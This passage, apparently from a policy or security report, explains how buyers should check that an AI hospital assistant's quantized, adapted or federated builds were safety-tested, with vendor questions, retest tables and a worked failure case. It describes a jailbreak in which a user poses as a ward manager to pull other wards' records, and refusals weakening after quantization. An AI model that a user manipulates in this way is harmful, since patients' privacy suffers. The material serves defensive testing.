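US medical device regulation has a more developed approach. A manufacturer normally needs new authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. For software that changes often, this could mean a new application every few months. The manufacturer can instead include a predetermined change control plan in an application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without applying again, as long as each one passes the agreed tests.

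The FDA's guidance for AI devices, which it finalised in December 2024, divides a plan into three parts. The manufacturer describes the planned modifications, sets out how it will make and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the hospital assistant were a medical device, its plan might contain:

| Part of the plan | Possible contents for the hospital assistant |
|---|---|
| Planned modifications | Up to fifty more rounds with the same twenty hospitals, then quantization to the same 4-bit format. No new base model, medical specialty or use |
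| Data | The types of record each hospital may use, a filter that runs at the hospital, and separate test records that never enter training |
| Training | Starting checkpoint, size of the adapter, method of combining updates, and limits on each hospital's influence |
| Testing | Medication answers and summaries, 2,141 harmful prompts with a 2-point margin, and over-refusal. All tests use the final 4-bit file, with results for each hospital |
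| Release | No release if any test fails. Hospitals receive notice of each update, and the vendor keeps the previous build for a rollback |
| Benefits and risks | Better handling of local abbreviations, weighed against weaker refusals or worse results at one hospital |

Under the guidance, manufacturers should also consider the combined effect of all planned changes. For the assistant, that means testing the federated learning rounds and the quantization together.

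The plan has to be specific, because the FDA couldn't judge the risks of a plan that said only "We may retrain and optimise the model", which would cover almost anything. The plan covers only the original twenty hospitals, so if a children's hospital wanted to join, the vendor would need to check whether it had to apply to the FDA again.

A good plan can still miss effects on other products. CERRE describes a hospital where one system estimates each patient's surgical risk and another uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. The first system's vendor improves it under an approved plan. The second system now receives scores from a different range and may work less well, even though its own vendor has changed nothing. Similarly, an update to the hospital assistant could disrupt any software that reads its summaries.

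### Should one assessment cover a whole family of builds?

The practical case for letting an assessment cover derived models is strong. If the hospital vendor offers four file formats and gives each of twenty hospitals its own adapter, it has eighty builds. Repeating a three-week red-team exercise for each would take one team more than four and a half years. A large company might pay for that, but a small one would probably stop offering the extra formats or stop updating the model. Hospitals could then lose useful corrections, and those with older hardware might have no build they could run.

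The case for naming the exact configuration is that a test result covers only one build, and other builds in the family may refuse fewer harmful requests. If a regulator accepts one report for the whole family, it may approve builds that nobody has tested. Developers also have a reason to define the family broadly. CERRE notes that providers can choose how broad to make their first conformity assessment, and that this choice affects who has to reassess the system later.

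Much of the disagreement goes away if the law treats naming a build and testing it as separate requirements. Recording the precision, file hash and adapter of the tested build takes almost no effort, which is why Ferrara calls for evaluators to report them. Developers may object that they change their servers too often to publish every detail, or that the details are commercially sensitive. They could keep a full record for regulators and customers and publish only the main settings.

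To limit retesting, a vendor could rely on the original red-team exercise for a derived build if that build passes a shorter comparison with a margin set in advance. A build that failed would need fuller testing or repair. Running the 2,141-prompt test on all eighty builds would produce about 171,000 replies to score, which is manageable for an automated judge with human checks.

This would still burden someone who shares quantized models as a hobby. It seems reasonable to ask that person only to state what they changed and that they did not test the changed model, and to require the company that sells it for use in a hospital to test it.

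## What should a security team ask a vendor?

The law rarely settles whether a changed model needs a new test, so a buyer usually has to get the facts from the vendor. The twelve questions below are for a security team about to buy an AI product or renew a contract for one. They begin with which build was tested, because a test result means little if nobody knows that.

The team should send the questions in writing and ask for supporting documents with each answer. "We didn't test that" is a useful reply because the team then knows what to test. The sample answers are for the hospital assistant from the earlier sections.

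### Which build did you test?

| Question | Evidence to request | Adequate answer | Inadequate answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Which exact build did you test, and when? | Test report with dates and the hash of the tested files | "The 16-bit build with this hash, from 4 to 22 May." | "Version 3 of our assistant." |
| 2. Is it the build we will receive? | Hashes of the delivered files, or the model name that the service returns with each reply | "No. We made yours from it, and here is every step." | "It's the same model." |

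If the vendor says it didn't test the exact version it ships, that answer is adequate because the team can then ask what changed. A vendor that says "It's the same model" may be sincere, since many people in sales think quantization only repackages a model, but that answer gives the team nothing to check.

A vendor that builds on another company's hosted model may not know the model's numerical precision. It can still give the model's name and version date, log the model name the service returns, and repeat its own safety test on a schedule. *C3 Model Lifecycle Management & Change Control*, a chapter of a security standard from the software security nonprofit OWASP, requires such a log, which must also record when the provider returns no name.

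### What have you changed since?

| Question | Evidence to request | Adequate answer | Inadequate answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3. How did you quantize it? | Method, measured bits per weight, calibration file, precision of the KV cache | "Round-to-nearest in groups of 64, 4.5 bits per weight, no calibration data, 16-bit cache." | "Industry-standard 4-bit, with no loss of quality." |
| 4. Which adapters did you add or merge, and in what order? | List of steps, with a hash after each | "We trained the adapter on the 4-bit build, merged it at 16 bits and quantized the result." | "Just some light fine-tuning." |
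| 5. How many federated rounds did you run, and who could join? | Log of the rounds, every client that ever took part, rules for admitting new ones, any filters | "Forty rounds with these twenty hospitals, all under contract. Each one filtered its own records." | "Your data never leaves your site." |

A buyer who has the model files can estimate the bits per weight by multiplying the file size in gigabytes by eight and dividing by the number of weights in billions. An eight-billion-weight model in a 4.5-gigabyte file has 4.5 bits per weight. If the file is only 3 gigabytes, the model has about 3 bits per weight, even if its label gives a different number. Ferrara measured bits per weight from the model files for the same reason.

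A vendor's answer about federated training may be true but inadequate if it covers only privacy. The security team needs to know whose data shaped the model. The vendor's list of clients has to cover every training round, because Li and colleagues found that damage from malicious clients persisted after those clients had left.

### How did you test it?

| Question | Evidence to request | Adequate answer | Inadequate answer |
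|---|---|---|---|
| 6. What surrounded the model during the test? | The test configuration next to the live one: system prompt, filters, tools, sampling, reasoning mode | "We ran it once bare and once with the live prompt and filters, at temperature 0.7, with five replies per prompt." | "We tested under realistic conditions." |
| 7. What did the testers look for, and in which languages? | Types of harm, prompts per language, over-refusal results, the red team's instructions and hours | "Privacy, medication and self-harm, in English and Spanish. Nobody tested Polish." | "It scored 99 percent on safety." |

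A security team should also ask whether the vendor tested the model with the same reasoning setting it ships with, because reasoning can change the result. In Ferrara's tests, letting a quantized model reason before it answered roughly halved unprompted stereotyping in some model families and had no effect in others. Results from tests with reasoning on may therefore not apply to a product that ships with it off.

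The testers' tools limit what they can find. *AI Red-Teaming Design*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, illustrates this with the example of a bank that hires people to try to break in. Lockpicks help them test the doors but could arouse suspicion if they try to talk their way past the staff. Similarly, testers whose software sends only single messages won't find a weakness that appears after ten turns of conversation.

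Buyers should also ask whether the test included open-ended questions that don't look like safety questions. One of Ferrara's prompts came from a landlord whose late-paying tenants were a mix of students and middle-aged people. The landlord didn't ask for a generalisation about either group, but a model may produce one anyway.

### Did you compare the builds?

| Question | Evidence to request | Adequate answer | Inadequate answer |
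|---|---|---|---|
| 8. Did you run the same tests on the original and on our build? | Both builds' labels for every prompt, and replays of known failures | "Yes. Your build did worse on 31 prompts and better on 27. Three of the eleven old failures still work." | "We found no significant difference." |
| 9. How many prompts did you use, and what margin did you set beforehand? | Test plan dated before the results | "2,141 prompts and a margin of 2 points. The 90 percent interval was −0.4 to +0.8." | "The scores were very close." |

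If the team has time for only two questions, it should ask whether it will receive the tested build and, if not, whether the vendor compared that build with the one it will deliver.

Some vendors may instead offer a separate red-team report for each build. These reports are worth reading for the failures they list, but they are a poor way to compare the builds. *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), a discussion paper from the UK online safety regulator Ofcom, explains that red-team results are hard to compare because red teams tailor their attacks to each model.

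### What happens when you change it again?

| Question | Evidence to request | Adequate answer | Inadequate answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10. Which changes make you test again? | Written policy, and the last case in which it applied | "Any change to the delivered files or to the precision of the cache." | "Major releases." |
| 11. How will you tell us, and can we test the new build first? | Contract clause, and the last notice you sent | "You get thirty days' notice, with access to both builds." | "We post updates on our blog." |
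| 12. Can we stay on this build or go back to it? | End date for support, and the record of a practice rollback | "Yes, for twelve months. We restore the weights, adapter, template and filters together." | "You always get the latest and safest version." |

A rollback has to restore everything together, because an old model behind a new filter is another combination nobody has tested. The *C3* chapter requires the same for the weights, configuration, adapters and any separate safety models.

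An old build won't contain defences against newer jailbreaks, so the buyer should ask whether the vendor can update the filters for that build. The buyer should also test each update.

### Which changes need which retest?

RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* lists evaluation, red-teaming and safety testing in all four phases of an AI system's life, so asking a vendor to test again is not unusual. How much testing is needed depends on how the model was changed.

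| Change | Suggested retest | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Same weights, new serving software | Quick check that the build works, then a short paired check (343 prompts, 5-point margin) | Measurement for capability, judgement for refusals |
| Standard 8-bit build | Short paired check | Measurement: most audits found little change |
| 4-bit build | Full paired test (2,141 prompts, 2-point margin), over-refusal test, replay of known failures | Measurement: builds shifted in both directions |
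| Build with fewer than 4 bits per weight | As for 4 bits, plus open-ended writing and bias tests | Measurement: large losses are common below about 3 bits |
| KV cache at lower precision | As for a 4-bit build | Measurement: some models lost most of their refusals |
| New system prompt or filter | Full paired test of the complete product | Judgement |
| New adapter, even from harmless data | As for a 4-bit build, plus several days of new red-teaming | Measurement for the paired test, judgement for the red-teaming |
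| More federated rounds | Short screen after each round, then the same full testing as for a new adapter before release | Measurement for harmful data, mostly judgement for harmless data |
| Merging an adapter and quantizing again | Full paired test of the final file | Judgement, based on studies of unlearning |
| New base model | New red-team exercise and full benchmarks | Judgement |

"Measurement" here means that experiments have shown how the change can affect a model. The amount of testing in every row is still a judgement, because no experiment has established how much each change needs.

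A vendor that makes several changes before a release can test once, on the final build, using the most demanding row that applies. Build B needs the full testing for federated rounds but not a separate test for each quantization.

The short check for 8-bit builds is more lenient than OWASP's standard. An April 2026 version of the *C3* chapter requires vendors to repeat the same safety tests on every model they compress by post-training quantization, with no exception for 8-bit builds. The short check seems defensible because 8-bit builds changed little in most audits, and a vendor is more likely to run a test that takes an hour than one that takes a week. But it would probably miss a rise of 2 or 3 points in harmful answers. A buyer that needs to meet the standard should ask for the full set of tests.

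If a model is quantized below 4 bits, its bias tests should include questions about rich and poor people. *Quantization Undoes Alignment* found that stereotyped answers became steadily more common as precision fell, and that socioeconomic status was the most affected category. A model used in a hospital could, for example, give different advice to patients who mention that they are unemployed.

### A report on build A, a delivery of build B

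Suppose a twenty-first hospital is thinking of buying the assistant. The vendor sends trial tablets and a safety report that lists eleven failures in red-teaming and none in a test of 520 harmful prompts. The hospital's security team asks for the hash of the tested build and finds that it doesn't match the files on the tablets.

The vendor first replies that the tablets run "the same model, optimised for your hardware". The security team asks for a list of every step since the test, and an engineer sends one. The testers examined build A, a 16-bit build, in May, but the tablets run build B, a 4-bit build that includes the adapter from round forty of federated training. None of the twenty hospitals in that training filtered its records, and secure aggregation prevented the vendor from seeing their individual updates.

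The team then asks whether anyone compared the two builds. The engineer sends a chart showing that summary quality improved by 2 percent, but nobody at the vendor has sent build B a harmful prompt.

The report is still worth something:

- The eleven failures tell the hospital what to try first on build B.
- The prompts and scoring rules are ready to use again, and any saved replies from build A provide half of a paired comparison.
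- The clean run is only weak evidence about build B, and it can't show what the forty rounds did.

The chart of summary quality is no evidence about refusals.

The team doesn't let nurses use build B yet, but it doesn't reject the product, because build B may be fine and finding out takes little work. It asks for the full paired test with a 2-point margin. The vendor runs 2,141 prompts on both builds, including many jailbreaks, which the clean run lacked.

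| | Build B harmful | Build B safe |
|---|---|---|
| Build A harmful | 28 | 32 |
| Build A safe | 96 | 1,985 |

Build A gives 60 harmful answers and build B gives 124. The rate rises by 64 / 2,141 = 3.0 percentage points, with a 90 percent interval from 2.1 to 3.9, so build B fails. The vendor also replays each of the eleven old failures 59 times. Four still occur, including the one in which a user poses as a ward manager to get a record from another ward.

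The hospital turns down build B and asks for build A, which it can run on a larger graphics card in its server room. The team checks that the build's hash matches the one in the report. Because build A also has the ward-manager weakness, the team changes the permissions in the records system so that the assistant can open only records from the ward where the nurse is working. Nurses go without the tablets and the local abbreviations for now. The vendor meanwhile adds safety training after round forty, quantizes the model again and submits the new build for the same test, with some new prompts.

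Even if build B had passed, the hospital would have wanted a few days of new red-teaming before using it on the wards, to look for weaknesses the fixed prompts don't cover.

### When the vendor can't answer

A small vendor may not have kept records, and a reseller may never have had any. The buyer can then test the build, restrict its use or write the missing duties into the contract, though these measures work best together.

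**Testing the build.** The hospital can start with the 30-second check that caught broken builds in Patodiya's study, then run a safety test. Without the original model, it can't measure how the results changed, but it can set a maximum rate of harmful answers and test against that. If the vendor hosts the model, the hospital should get written permission before testing, because a burst of harmful prompts looks like an attack and could get its account suspended.

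Hiring outside testers is another option, but choosing them takes some care. Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder* describes buyers who struggle to tell whether a firm can test how a system behaves or only runs a packaged set of jailbreak prompts. OWASP's *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling* lists warning signs and good signs. A hospital should also require the testers to record the hash of the build they attack.

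**Restricting its use.** The safest limits don't depend on the model's refusals. If the assistant has no access to other wards' records, no jailbreak can extract them. The hospital could also let it draft summaries that a nurse checks, but not answer questions about medication. For high-assurance systems, the *C3* chapter requires that the system stop or someone explicitly approve its use if the provider reveals too little about the model's identity or its changes.

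A security team that wants to change its vendor contract can adapt a clause from the US General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for federal agencies. *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026) reported that the clause took effect on 19 October 2026. GSA issued it as a "deviation", which lets the agency use the clause before formal rulemaking, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026).

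The clause combines notice of a model change with access to the new model and tests by the buyer. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, recommends the same structure for private contracts and prioritizes terms that connect a promised right to something the buyer can test. Notice alone doesn't do this. A hospital that learns on Monday that its model will change on Friday has no time to examine the change.

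GSA's June draft gives an example of what such a term might contain. According to the law firm PilieroMazza, contractors would have to give notice of routine model updates, changes of provider and losses of safety. They would also have to make reasonable efforts to offer access to the old and new models at the same time, for 30 days with a major version and 15 days with a minor one. Fifteen days is enough for a paired test but not for a three-week red-team exercise. The duty to report losses of safety also has a gap, because a contractor that never tests the new model won't know of any losses to report.

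A hospital might ask for these terms:

- A "change" is any difference in the model files, numerical precision, adapters, standing instructions or filters, even if the version name stays the same.
- With each change, the vendor supplies a signed record of the build and the results of the agreed paired test.
- The hospital can use the old and new builds side by side for 30 days, and may send harmful prompts to both.
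- The vendor gives notice before a new client joins the federated training.
- If the new build fails, the hospital may keep the old one. If the vendor withdraws the old one, the hospital may leave without a penalty.
- The vendor may install an urgent security fix at once, but must test it within an agreed time afterwards.

Testing a build achieves little if the security team cannot refuse it. Ofcom similarly advises firms that use red teaming to keep the option to stop a model's rollout if the model proves too vulnerable.

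Vendors will resist some of these terms, since running two builds side by side costs money. Zava warns private buyers not to assume they have GSA's bargaining power, and a single hospital certainly doesn't. Twenty hospitals that already train a model together might do better by negotiating together. If the vendor will agree to only one term, the definition of what counts as a change is probably the most valuable, because every other right depends on it.

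### Do existing questionnaires ask about precision?

Many security teams already send vendors a standard questionnaire. The best-known AI questionnaires cover versions and changes, but a vendor can often complete them without stating its model's numerical precision.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, publishes a catalogue of security measures called the AI Controls Matrix. Version 1.1 has 247 control objectives in 18 areas, according to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* (2026). Vendors assess themselves against it with the Alliance's *AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ) v1.1* (2026), which has room to justify their answers and provide evidence.

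The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICM and AI-CAIQ FAQ* (2025) explains that the questions correspond to the matrix's controls. Those controls are broad. The one on configuration baselines requires a company to document its authorised changes and review them at least once a year, but it doesn't mention quantization. A vendor could meet it without telling the buyer that the product runs at 4 bits.

More detail appears in the instructions for auditors, the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026). Under the same control, auditors check that the baseline covers "quantized/distilled variants". They also take a sample of recent or risky changes and look for safety results compared with the previous version. Other checks cover several of the twelve questions:

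- whether customers can keep a version or reject an update that affects performance
- whether the documentation matches the current model
- whether the provider updates its analysis of attacks when the model changes
- whether it gives customers checksums, and verifies them at least once a year and whenever a model changes hands

OWASP's AI Security Verification Standard addresses this question most directly. Under requirement 3.2.7 in the April text, a vendor must repeat its safety tests on the compressed model itself and keep the results in a separate record linked to that build's version or hash. This is a level 2 requirement, and OWASP recommends level 2 for systems that process personal data, which would include the hospital assistant. OWASP also suggests that buyers use the standard to evaluate vendors.

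| | Alliance's controls (basis of its questionnaire) | Alliance's audit guidelines | OWASP *C3* chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version or hash | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Quantized builds | Not by name | Yes | Yes |
| Safety test of every quantized build | No | No, only a sample of changes | Yes |
| Comparison with the earlier version | No | Yes | Not explicitly |
| Margin set in advance | No | No, but asks for acceptance thresholds | No, but requires pass/fail thresholds |
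| Federated rounds | Not by name | Not by name | Not by name |

The table covers the Alliance's controls and guidelines on change management and model security, where these questions belong.

An auditor who samples ten changes out of a hundred may never look at the build that a particular hospital uses. OWASP's rule avoids that problem, but a build can get worse and still pass a fixed threshold, as when its refusal rate falls from 99 to 91 percent and the vendor's threshold is 90. Neither approach deals directly with federated training. OWASP's chapter has rules on who may authorise further training and on saving checkpoints between stages, but not on who may contribute data to a shared model.

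A security team can therefore keep its usual questionnaire for the rest of the product and attach the twelve questions. If it uses the Alliance's form, it can ask the vendor to enter the tested build's hash and bits per weight as evidence for the answer on configuration baselines. If it uses OWASP's standard, it should check the wording in the stable 1.0 release and quote the version with each requirement number, because the numbers can change between releases.
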